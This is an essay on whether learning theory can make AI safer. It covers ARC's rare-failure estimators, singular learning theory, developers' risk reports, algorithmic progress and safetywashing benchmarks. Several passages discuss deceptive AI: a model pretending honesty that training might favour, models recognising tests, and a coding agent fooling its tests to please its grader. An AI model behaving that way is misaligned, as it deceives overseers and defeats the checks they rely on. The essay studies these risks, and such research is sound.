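ARC starts from what it calls the presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Take a logic puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which concerns three yes-or-no variables and fails for one of their eight combinations. A random assignment satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, it would satisfy all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. Someone sampling at random would need more than 600,000 tries to expect a single success. The heuristic estimate takes one line of arithmetic,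 though conditions that share variables can push the true figure up or down. A better estimator corrects for that by examining the puzzle's structure.

ARC tried related ideas on small language models. In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. One searched for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrected for the search. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the rare case. The search gave better estimates, but methods that used the model's internals still beat plain sampling, as the talk *Low probability estimation* also reports. The experiments estimated the chance of particular words, which is much easier to define than the chance of a catastrophe.

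The Alignment Research Center then moved to simpler models and more theory. In *Competing with sampling*, it reported that 2025 had brought its fastest progress since at least 2022, mostly because it had adopted the more concrete goal of doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. This goal rests on a belief, the "matching sampling principle", that for any process that starts from random input, some "mechanistic" estimator of the average output does at least as well as sampling. A mechanistic estimator uses the structure of the computation, such as a network's weights, and does not rely on unseen behaviour resembling the behaviour already seen.

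This principle is still a conjecture, but ARC has proved special cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes one of the best, an algorithm that uses the weights of a plain multilayer network to estimate its average output more efficiently than sampling. The result applies to networks with random weights, and its accuracy is an average over such networks. A single ReLU unit is a simple example of how calculation can replace sampling. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

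ARC had also made a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling. The squared error of an average of n samples is proportional to 1/n, and adding this up over all n gives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires improving on sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they achieved this for several problems, including logic puzzles of the kind above, but that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof during a collaboration with ARC. The disproof does not refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling.

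These theorems are still far from making a model safer. According to Winer, ARC hopes to detect structure in the weights as it appears during training, use that structure to improve an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Random networks have none of the learned structure that makes a trained model dangerous, so finding that structure is essential. The plan also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot, which have no neat mathematical description. It also needs a precise definition of good behaviour, which is an obstacle for guaranteed safe AI too. Winer acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either.

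If the plan worked, it would remove the weakness in debate's guarantee, because the estimate would cover the failures themselves, including those that appear only when a model has a suitable opportunity. So far, all the evidence for the plan comes from simple or small systems.

### Which solution will training prefer?

Singular learning theory describes which solutions a Bayesian learner would favour when several fit the training data about equally well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

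A Bayesian learner doesn't search for a single good setting. It starts with a probability for every possible setting and then raises the probability of those that predict the data well. A region of similar settings therefore gains probability if its settings fit better, or if more of them fit well. Watanabe showed that after n examples, a region's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy:

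F = nL + λ log n

L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set to come close to that loss. If good settings are those whose loss is within a small tolerance of L, making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks their volume by a factor of 100^λ. In a model with two weights that both affect the loss, the good settings form a small disc whose area shrinks by a factor of 100, so λ is 1. If only one weight affects the loss, they form a strip whose area shrinks by a factor of 10, so λ is ½. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings produce it.

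Suppose a network could solve a task in two ways, and the more complicated solution has a loss 0.001 lower but a λ 40 higher. The complicated solution becomes more probable once 0.001n exceeds 40 log n. At 100,000 examples, the two sides are 100 and 461, so the simple solution is far more probable. The two sides become equal at about 530,000 examples, and around that point the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it over about 10,000 examples. A developer who tested the model at 500,000 examples would see no sign in its behaviour that this change was coming.

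The formula also has a troubling consequence for safety. An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest might have exactly the same training loss. The term nL would then be equal for both, so λ determines which is more probable. More data of the same kind increasingly favours the simpler model, even if that model is only pretending. If their values of λ differ by 1, the simpler one is about a million times more probable after a million examples. Nobody knows whether honesty or pretence is simpler in a large language model.

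Researchers can estimate λ near the weights that training finds, and they call the result the local learning coefficient. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a practical method in 2023. It repeatedly disturbs the weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, measures the average rise in loss, and multiplies it by n/log n. With 100,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 87.

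This coefficient measures something real in trained networks. Timaeus, a non-profit that applies the theory to AI safety, and its collaborators tracked it as a two-layer language model trained. They divided training into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow one another, then longer phrases, and later formed a circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The stages were much clearer in the coefficient than in the loss. In 2025 they also found that local learning coefficients in Pythia, a family of open language models, closely tracked how far the models could be compressed.

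The coefficient hasn't yet given anyone warning of a harmful trait. UK AISI's agenda lists as an open question whether it can predict sudden changes in honesty. The institute is also interested in a newer measure from the same researchers, susceptibility, which describes how parts of a model respond to small changes in the training data. It hopes to use this to work out what change in the data would produce a given change in behaviour. A developer could then search for situations in which a model would become harmful, without having to understand the entire network.

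The usual objection is that the theory concerns Bayesian learning, and nobody trains large networks that way. A Bayesian learner in effect compares all regions at once, while gradient descent follows one path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. So the figure of 530,000 examples can't be taken as a forecast for a real training run. The experiments partly answer this objection by showing that the coefficient is informative about networks trained by gradient descent, and so useful for measuring them. But they don't show that the formula describes how gradient descent selects between solutions, which matters most for predicting deception.

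### Modest claims for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think researchers in singular learning theory share the goal of their own learning mechanics but use different tools. Their aims include providing "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", less hyperparameter tuning, and better tools for designing datasets. Their direct argument about safety is fairly brief. They expect some regulation of AI to be necessary and think it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

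Simon and colleagues are more specific about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Its researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations and is active on only a small share of inputs. The work on emergent misalignment that identified a "persona" this way depends on such assumptions. If theorists could show when the assumptions hold, an auditor would know when to trust a tool for detecting signs of deception. They also collect evidence that different networks often learn similar internal representations. If so, a finding about one model might apply to others, though Simon and colleagues note that the amount of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

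They don't claim that learning mechanics could identify deception by itself. In their view it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and it mainly describes averages. Its practical successes, such as μP, have made training cheaper. The case for it as safety research therefore depends on interpretability researchers making good use of it later.

### The argument from history

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave a reason to doubt all these programmes in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 essay series. They argued that many talented people have worked on the mathematical theory of deep learning, but it has rarely made models more capable, and most advances came from experiments. Because theory did so little for capabilities research, which had far more researchers and money, they thought it was unlikely to help safety much. They recommended that researchers put their effort into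 experiments on real models instead.

The history supports much of this, though boosting, AdaGrad and μP are exceptions. "Rarely" is fair, while "never" would be wrong.

Theory's record in improving capabilities is a weak guide to its value for safety. A developer who wants a more accurate model can try ten versions and keep the best, because tests can measure accuracy within days. Trial and error works much less well when failures are rare, when a model behaves differently because it detects a test, or when the first failure is catastrophic. Safety may therefore need theory that capabilities never needed. Cryptography is a better precedent than image recognition, because using a cipher for a while without noticing a break-in doesn't establish that it is secure. Differential privacy and randomized smoothing fit this pattern too, since both replaced informal protections that attackers kept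 defeating.

This reply shows that safety needs something experiments can't easily supply, but not that theory can supply it. Researchers in cryptography and privacy could specify the attacker's goal, but nobody has managed that for manipulation or deception. Hendrycks and Woodside's conclusion seems right about theory that only explains average performance, but less convincing about work on rare or deliberate failures, where the historical comparison is weakest.

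The history may also be a poor guide because AI can now do some of the theoretical work. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, thinks that years of theoretical work on alignment have come nowhere near a solution. But he writes that AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, and suggests that human theorists should concentrate on breaking alignment into concrete mathematical problems that AI could solve. The disproof of ARC's conjecture is already a small example of this. Before the recent advances, UK AISI had a similar plan to turn gaps in safety arguments into well-defined problems for outside mathematicians.

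AI systems can settle a conjecture once someone has stated it precisely, but the hard part of this field has often been finding a statement that is both provable and relevant to real models. The false theorem about Adam and the true theorem about stable debates are both about simplified settings. Faster proofs make it quicker to find out which statements are true, but someone still has to check whether the assumptions fit real models.

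### What developers rely on now

The leading companies currently base their safety claims on testing and monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more structured argument about harm from misaligned models. Its claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, training processes it designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. These are sensible kinds of evidence,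 but each yields a judgement such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" rather than a bound.

The report lists several limitations that theorists are trying to address. Models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and singular learning theory describes changes of this sort. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a mechanistic estimator wouldn't depend on tests. Some harmful behaviour might appear only in particular contexts that are hard to find, a problem UK AISI hopes to address with susceptibilities. But these methods don't yet work well enough on large models to support a claim in such a report.

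METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was most likely right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them suspect that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

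The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's review. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

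## Does this research speed up capabilities more than safety?

METR accepted that Anthropic's models were low-risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. Research meant to make AI safer could therefore increase risk if it mostly helps developers build more capable models. Nobody designed μP, Muon or better learning-rate schedules to make models safer, and all of them can make training cheaper. How worrying this is depends partly on how much of AI's progress has come from theory.

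### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a modified Chinchilla formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better algorithms make a model perform as if it had more weights and more training data, and that these "effective" quantities both grow exponentially. Computing power is roughly proportional to weights times data, so if effective weights and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective computing power would double every 8. They estimated that it doubled every 8.4 months, which means it grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

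That figure is very uncertain. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later reviewed estimates whose margins of error ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess, which includes training after pretraining, was 10 times a year, probably between 2 and 50. He also conceded that one critic's correction could make the growth rate in his paper up to nine times slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on that post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing power.

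In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced the gains, which at Ho's rate come to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-2 and its successors, and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped, so the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9, not the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

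Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that save more computing power as models get bigger. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach one level of loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and got the following breakdown. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

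| Change | Saving in computing power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The product is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. It also relies on a very long extrapolation, since the largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights and the LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 budget. But if the pattern holds, part of the progress Ho measured came from adding compute rather than from new inventions. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would have appeared to make algorithmic progress every year.

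Better data probably account for some of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined a typical training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year. The newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power and scored the models on fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for large models.

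*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any expertise, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, it looks at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model to match GPT-2 for $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning algorithms (5) and software tuned to the hardware (2.5).

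### How much of this came from theory?

Learning theory research probably doesn't speed up capabilities much. Researchers at Google developed the Transformer because they wanted a better and faster translation model, and they didn't get the idea from a theorem. The form of Chinchilla's formula came from learning theory, but DeepMind's experiments would have led to the same advice without it. Mixture-of-experts models, listed in the last row of the table, didn't come from learning theory either.

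Optimizers are the best candidate for a capabilities gain that came from theory. Adam descends from AdaGrad, whose inventors were trying to lower a regret bound. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer saved less than a factor of two. Even a full factor of two, credited entirely to theory, would be under 9 per cent of the total on the logarithmic scale, and Hinton and others who made AdaGrad usable for deep networks deserve part of that credit. A reasonable guess for theory's share up to 2023 is a few per cent, though nobody has measured it.

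The guess could be too low, because these studies count only savings in computing power at a fixed level of performance. Patel and Han think better training recipes were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more computing power without the run breaking down. The formula for starting weights by He and colleagues did this for deep image networks. Such a contribution shows up in the statistics as growth in computing power, not as better algorithms. The studies also leave out the cost of tuning, which μP reduces.

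The uncertainty about the overall rate of progress also affects estimates of how much time an advance saves. Suppose a theorist's optimizer lets a developer train with about 9 per cent fewer tokens, roughly Muon's advantage on the larger models that Wen and colleagues tested. That equals about five weeks of progress at Ho's rate, but more than four months of progress in core algorithms if they improve by only 30 per cent a year.

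### Who uses the results?

Even a small contribution could do more for capabilities than for safety, because developers adopt capabilities results more readily. Every developer wants cheaper training, and a few test runs are enough to show whether a new optimizer helps. Kimi K2 was trained with Muon less than a year after the optimizer emerged from a public contest. Applying a safety result usually requires someone to give something up. The theorem about prover-estimator debate has no safety benefit until a developer trains its systems to debate, and differential privacy helps only if the developer accepts a worse model.

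Efficient methods don't reach everyone immediately, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models and separated progress shared across the field from advantages specific to one company. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. But the most efficient developer used its computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and models from the same company could differ by a factor of 40. These gaps would be hard to explain if everyone adopted every good method at once. Some of them reflect private data, which other companies can't adopt as they would a published theorem.

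Some alignment researchers argue more broadly that the science of deep learning is a poor cause for people worried about safety because it isn't neglected. Academics and AI companies already want to know why networks learn, and an insight into why training works is likely to improve training. For example, if a researcher discovered that only part of some component matters to a model's performance, a developer could remove the rest and use the saved compute for a bigger model. Defenders reply that understanding trained models is neglected, because training works so well that companies can make progress without understanding the models it produces. Both sides can be right, since "the science of deep learning" covers everything from optimizers to the origins of deception.

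The mathematician Daniel Murfet accepts that his field, singular learning theory, could help capabilities as well as safety. If it explained why loss falls as a power law, he writes, someone might use the explanation to raise the exponent. That would be a bigger gain than a better optimizer. Suppose avoidable loss falls as a power law in computing power with exponent 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues measured for their Transformers, and a theorist finds a way to raise the exponent to 0.1. If both curves start at the same point, the change would reduce the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.6 after a thousandfold increase in computing power and 2.6 after a millionfold increase.

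Like LeCun, Murfet notes that steam engines came before thermodynamics, but he adds that the theory later made much better engines possible. He still favours going ahead with the research because, in his view, people already seem to know enough to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) but not enough to align it, so "we have to take some risks".

That conclusion depends on capabilities research not needing the theory. Murfet told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that progress in capabilities so far "requires essentially no theory", while alignment might be a different kind of problem that does need it. He would reconsider if capabilities stalled for lack of theory while experiments were solving the main problems of alignment. He admitted that he had no systematic way to weigh the two effects, and that one theoretical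 breakthrough could quickly make his answer look foolish.

Murfet has a stake in his field continuing, but his test is sensible, and so far neither half of his condition has been met. Models have kept improving rapidly with little help from learning theory, and METR's review doesn't suggest that experiments have solved alignment. The situation would change if developers ran out of other ways to improve their models, which is the case the steam-engine comparison describes.

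### Induction heads

Induction heads are one interpretability finding that did influence new designs. An induction head is a part of a Transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

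Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues investigated why state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text, were worse at language than Transformers. They made a small test of what an induction head does and a similar test of recalling paired items. Existing state-space models did badly on them. Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 that passed both tests, and it came close to matching a Transformer on ordinary text. In 2023 Dao and Albert Gu used the induction test again for a successor, Mamba. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba still passed the test on sequences of about a million tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models mix layers from this family with attention.

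So interpretability research at a company founded over safety concerns gave designers a test, and the resulting designs reached a major developer. How much time this saved is harder to judge. Researchers were working on state-space models for long sequences before 2022, and the recall test came from older work on memory in neural networks, so Fu and colleagues had another way to find the weakness. The finding also helped safety research. Timaeus and its collaborators could look for the formation of this circuit, among other events, when they checked whether the local learning coefficient responds to real changes inside a network.

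The case also shows how difficult it would be to confine such findings to safety research. Olsson and colleagues weren't trying to improve architectures, and nobody reading their paper in early 2022 could have been confident that it would lead to a new architecture.

### Would developers get there anyway?

One answer to the worry is that theory has done too little to speed anything up, and the estimate of a few per cent supports this. But Hendrycks and Woodside doubt that a theory with so little effect could help safety either. The people who want to fund this research expect it to become more powerful, so they can't rely entirely on its past weakness.

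A better answer is that developers can get the same gains through experiments. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, another 10 per cent would cost about $25,000, less than the smallest grant from the Alignment Project. Gains on a tiny model may not carry over to a large one, and testing them at scale costs far more. But the largest developers can afford those tests, and Zhou and colleagues have shown that a learning rate fitted to small runs can beat μP.

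Computing power also matters more than ideas for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of these models' performance to it. Many past improvements worked better at large scale, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without also limiting computing power would be ineffective. If so, theorists who withheld their results would probably delay capabilities very little.

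This argument assumes that the past pattern will continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were increasing the scale. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different improvements, and theory might be more useful in finding them. Murfet said he would have to think again in a similar situation.

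Some questions also matter much more for safety than for capabilities. A tighter bound on the worst output an attacker can get from a model doesn't lower the loss on ordinary text. Neither does an estimate of how often the model will fail on inputs too rare to sample. Learning-rate theory mainly helps capabilities and has almost no direct use in safety. Work on which traits reinforcement learning spreads helps both. A developer could use it to detect a model that is learning to please its grader, but such models also make worse products, since a coding agent that fools its tests hasn't done the job. This commercial use is partly good for safety, because it gives companies a reason to adopt the finding.

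### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

This question would be easier to settle if researchers could measure safety separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many popular safety tests don't separate the two. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, using the single direction along which the models differed most. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each of a range of safety tests, where a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

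| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
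| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between students' mathematics scores on the two main American college admission tests is 81.5 per cent. Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

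The choice of formula can be enough to make a safety metric track capabilities. The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error are both meant to measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent for the Brier score and 20.1 per cent for the calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks when a model is accurate, so a better-informed model gets a better score even if its confidence is no more reliable.

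There are reasonable objections to drawing too much from these correlations. Telling fewer falsehoods is a benefit even if it comes from capability, although Ren and colleagues would answer that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't fix. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a technique improves a particular model. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed would help, but think researchers tend to abandon that rule once a test becomes popular. It is also odd to call QuALITY a safety test, because researchers use its questions in experiments that test whether ways of supervising AI systems help. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so later safety training may have changed some of the figures, especially for jailbreaks.

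The paper also calls "alignment theory" counterproductive. It directs this criticism at long chains of verbal argument about what would be useful for safety, not at mathematics. Its last author, Dan Hendrycks, had already argued for experiments over theory in *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

Learning theory's practical successes fare badly by this standard. Anything that makes pretraining cheaper should raise scores in the top half of the table and lower them in the bottom half, unless developers intervene. The theoretical guarantees do much better. Randomized smoothing and differential privacy both lower accuracy, so they are clearly not capabilities research. In vision models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8 per cent between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the small, deliberate changes that smoothing protects against, so making a model larger doesn't by itself provide that protection.

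### Does it matter that AI can now write proofs?

Theory used to be slow because few people could do it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. This took less human effort than any mathematics department could have managed.

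AI has been proving results in learning theory for about a year. For some learners, average error can rise as they get more data, and in 2019 Tom Viering and colleagues asked when this can be ruled out. One open case was the very simple task of estimating a normal distribution (a bell curve) by choosing the values that make the data most probable. In December 2025 Mark Sellke and Steven Yin published a proof that more data never increases the average error in this case, under a standard measure of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had found the argument without any hints about strategy. Sellke and Yin prompted it and checked the result.

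The theorem illustrates both the value and the limits of proofs that take little effort to produce. It settles a question that specialists had left open for six years. But it assumes that the data come from a normal distribution, so we can't use it to predict whether a language model will get worse with more text.

The history of learning theory suggests that this problem will be common. For example, the bound for a million-weight network and Ben-David and colleagues' theorem about new settings are both correct but of little use to engineers, and proving them faster wouldn't have changed that. Adam's convergence theorem is the main exception because its proof was wrong, but correcting it made little difference.

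The argument that proofs requiring little effort will help less than people hope is fairly strong, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the most useful theory, including boosting, began with a question whose answer wasn't obvious, and the proof itself supplied the method. If AI systems can answer hundreds of such questions, a few of the answers may turn out to be useful algorithms. Second, when proofs take little effort, researchers can discard bad assumptions quickly. The model that disproved ARC's stronger conjecture about mechanistic estimators may have saved ARC's researchers years of work on something false. A theorist who can get an answer in an afternoon can try twenty versions of an assumption and keep the one that best fits real networks.

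It isn't clear whether capabilities or safety gains more. Developers rarely needed proofs to improve their models because they could run tests, so making proofs easier to produce removes an obstacle that mattered more for safety. But the AI systems that produce those proofs can also run experiments. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could probably have found many past improvements in training data by trying different datasets and measuring the results. Rare failures are much harder to test for, so automation may speed up both capabilities and safety research and still leave safety further behind.

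AI systems might become good enough at theory to explain deep learning before people do, and some conclude that human theorists needn't work on it. Deep learning is a convenient subject for an automated scientist because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the equations that govern training are known exactly, and a researcher can record every weight and gradient and repeat the experiment at will. They think deep learning is hard to explain because it is complex, not because anything is hidden.

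But people would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. This is easy for an optimizer, because they can train a model with it and look at the loss. It is much harder if an AI system produces a proof that its successor will be honest. Someone would have to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe the real successor, and the honesty of the system that wrote the proof may also be in doubt.
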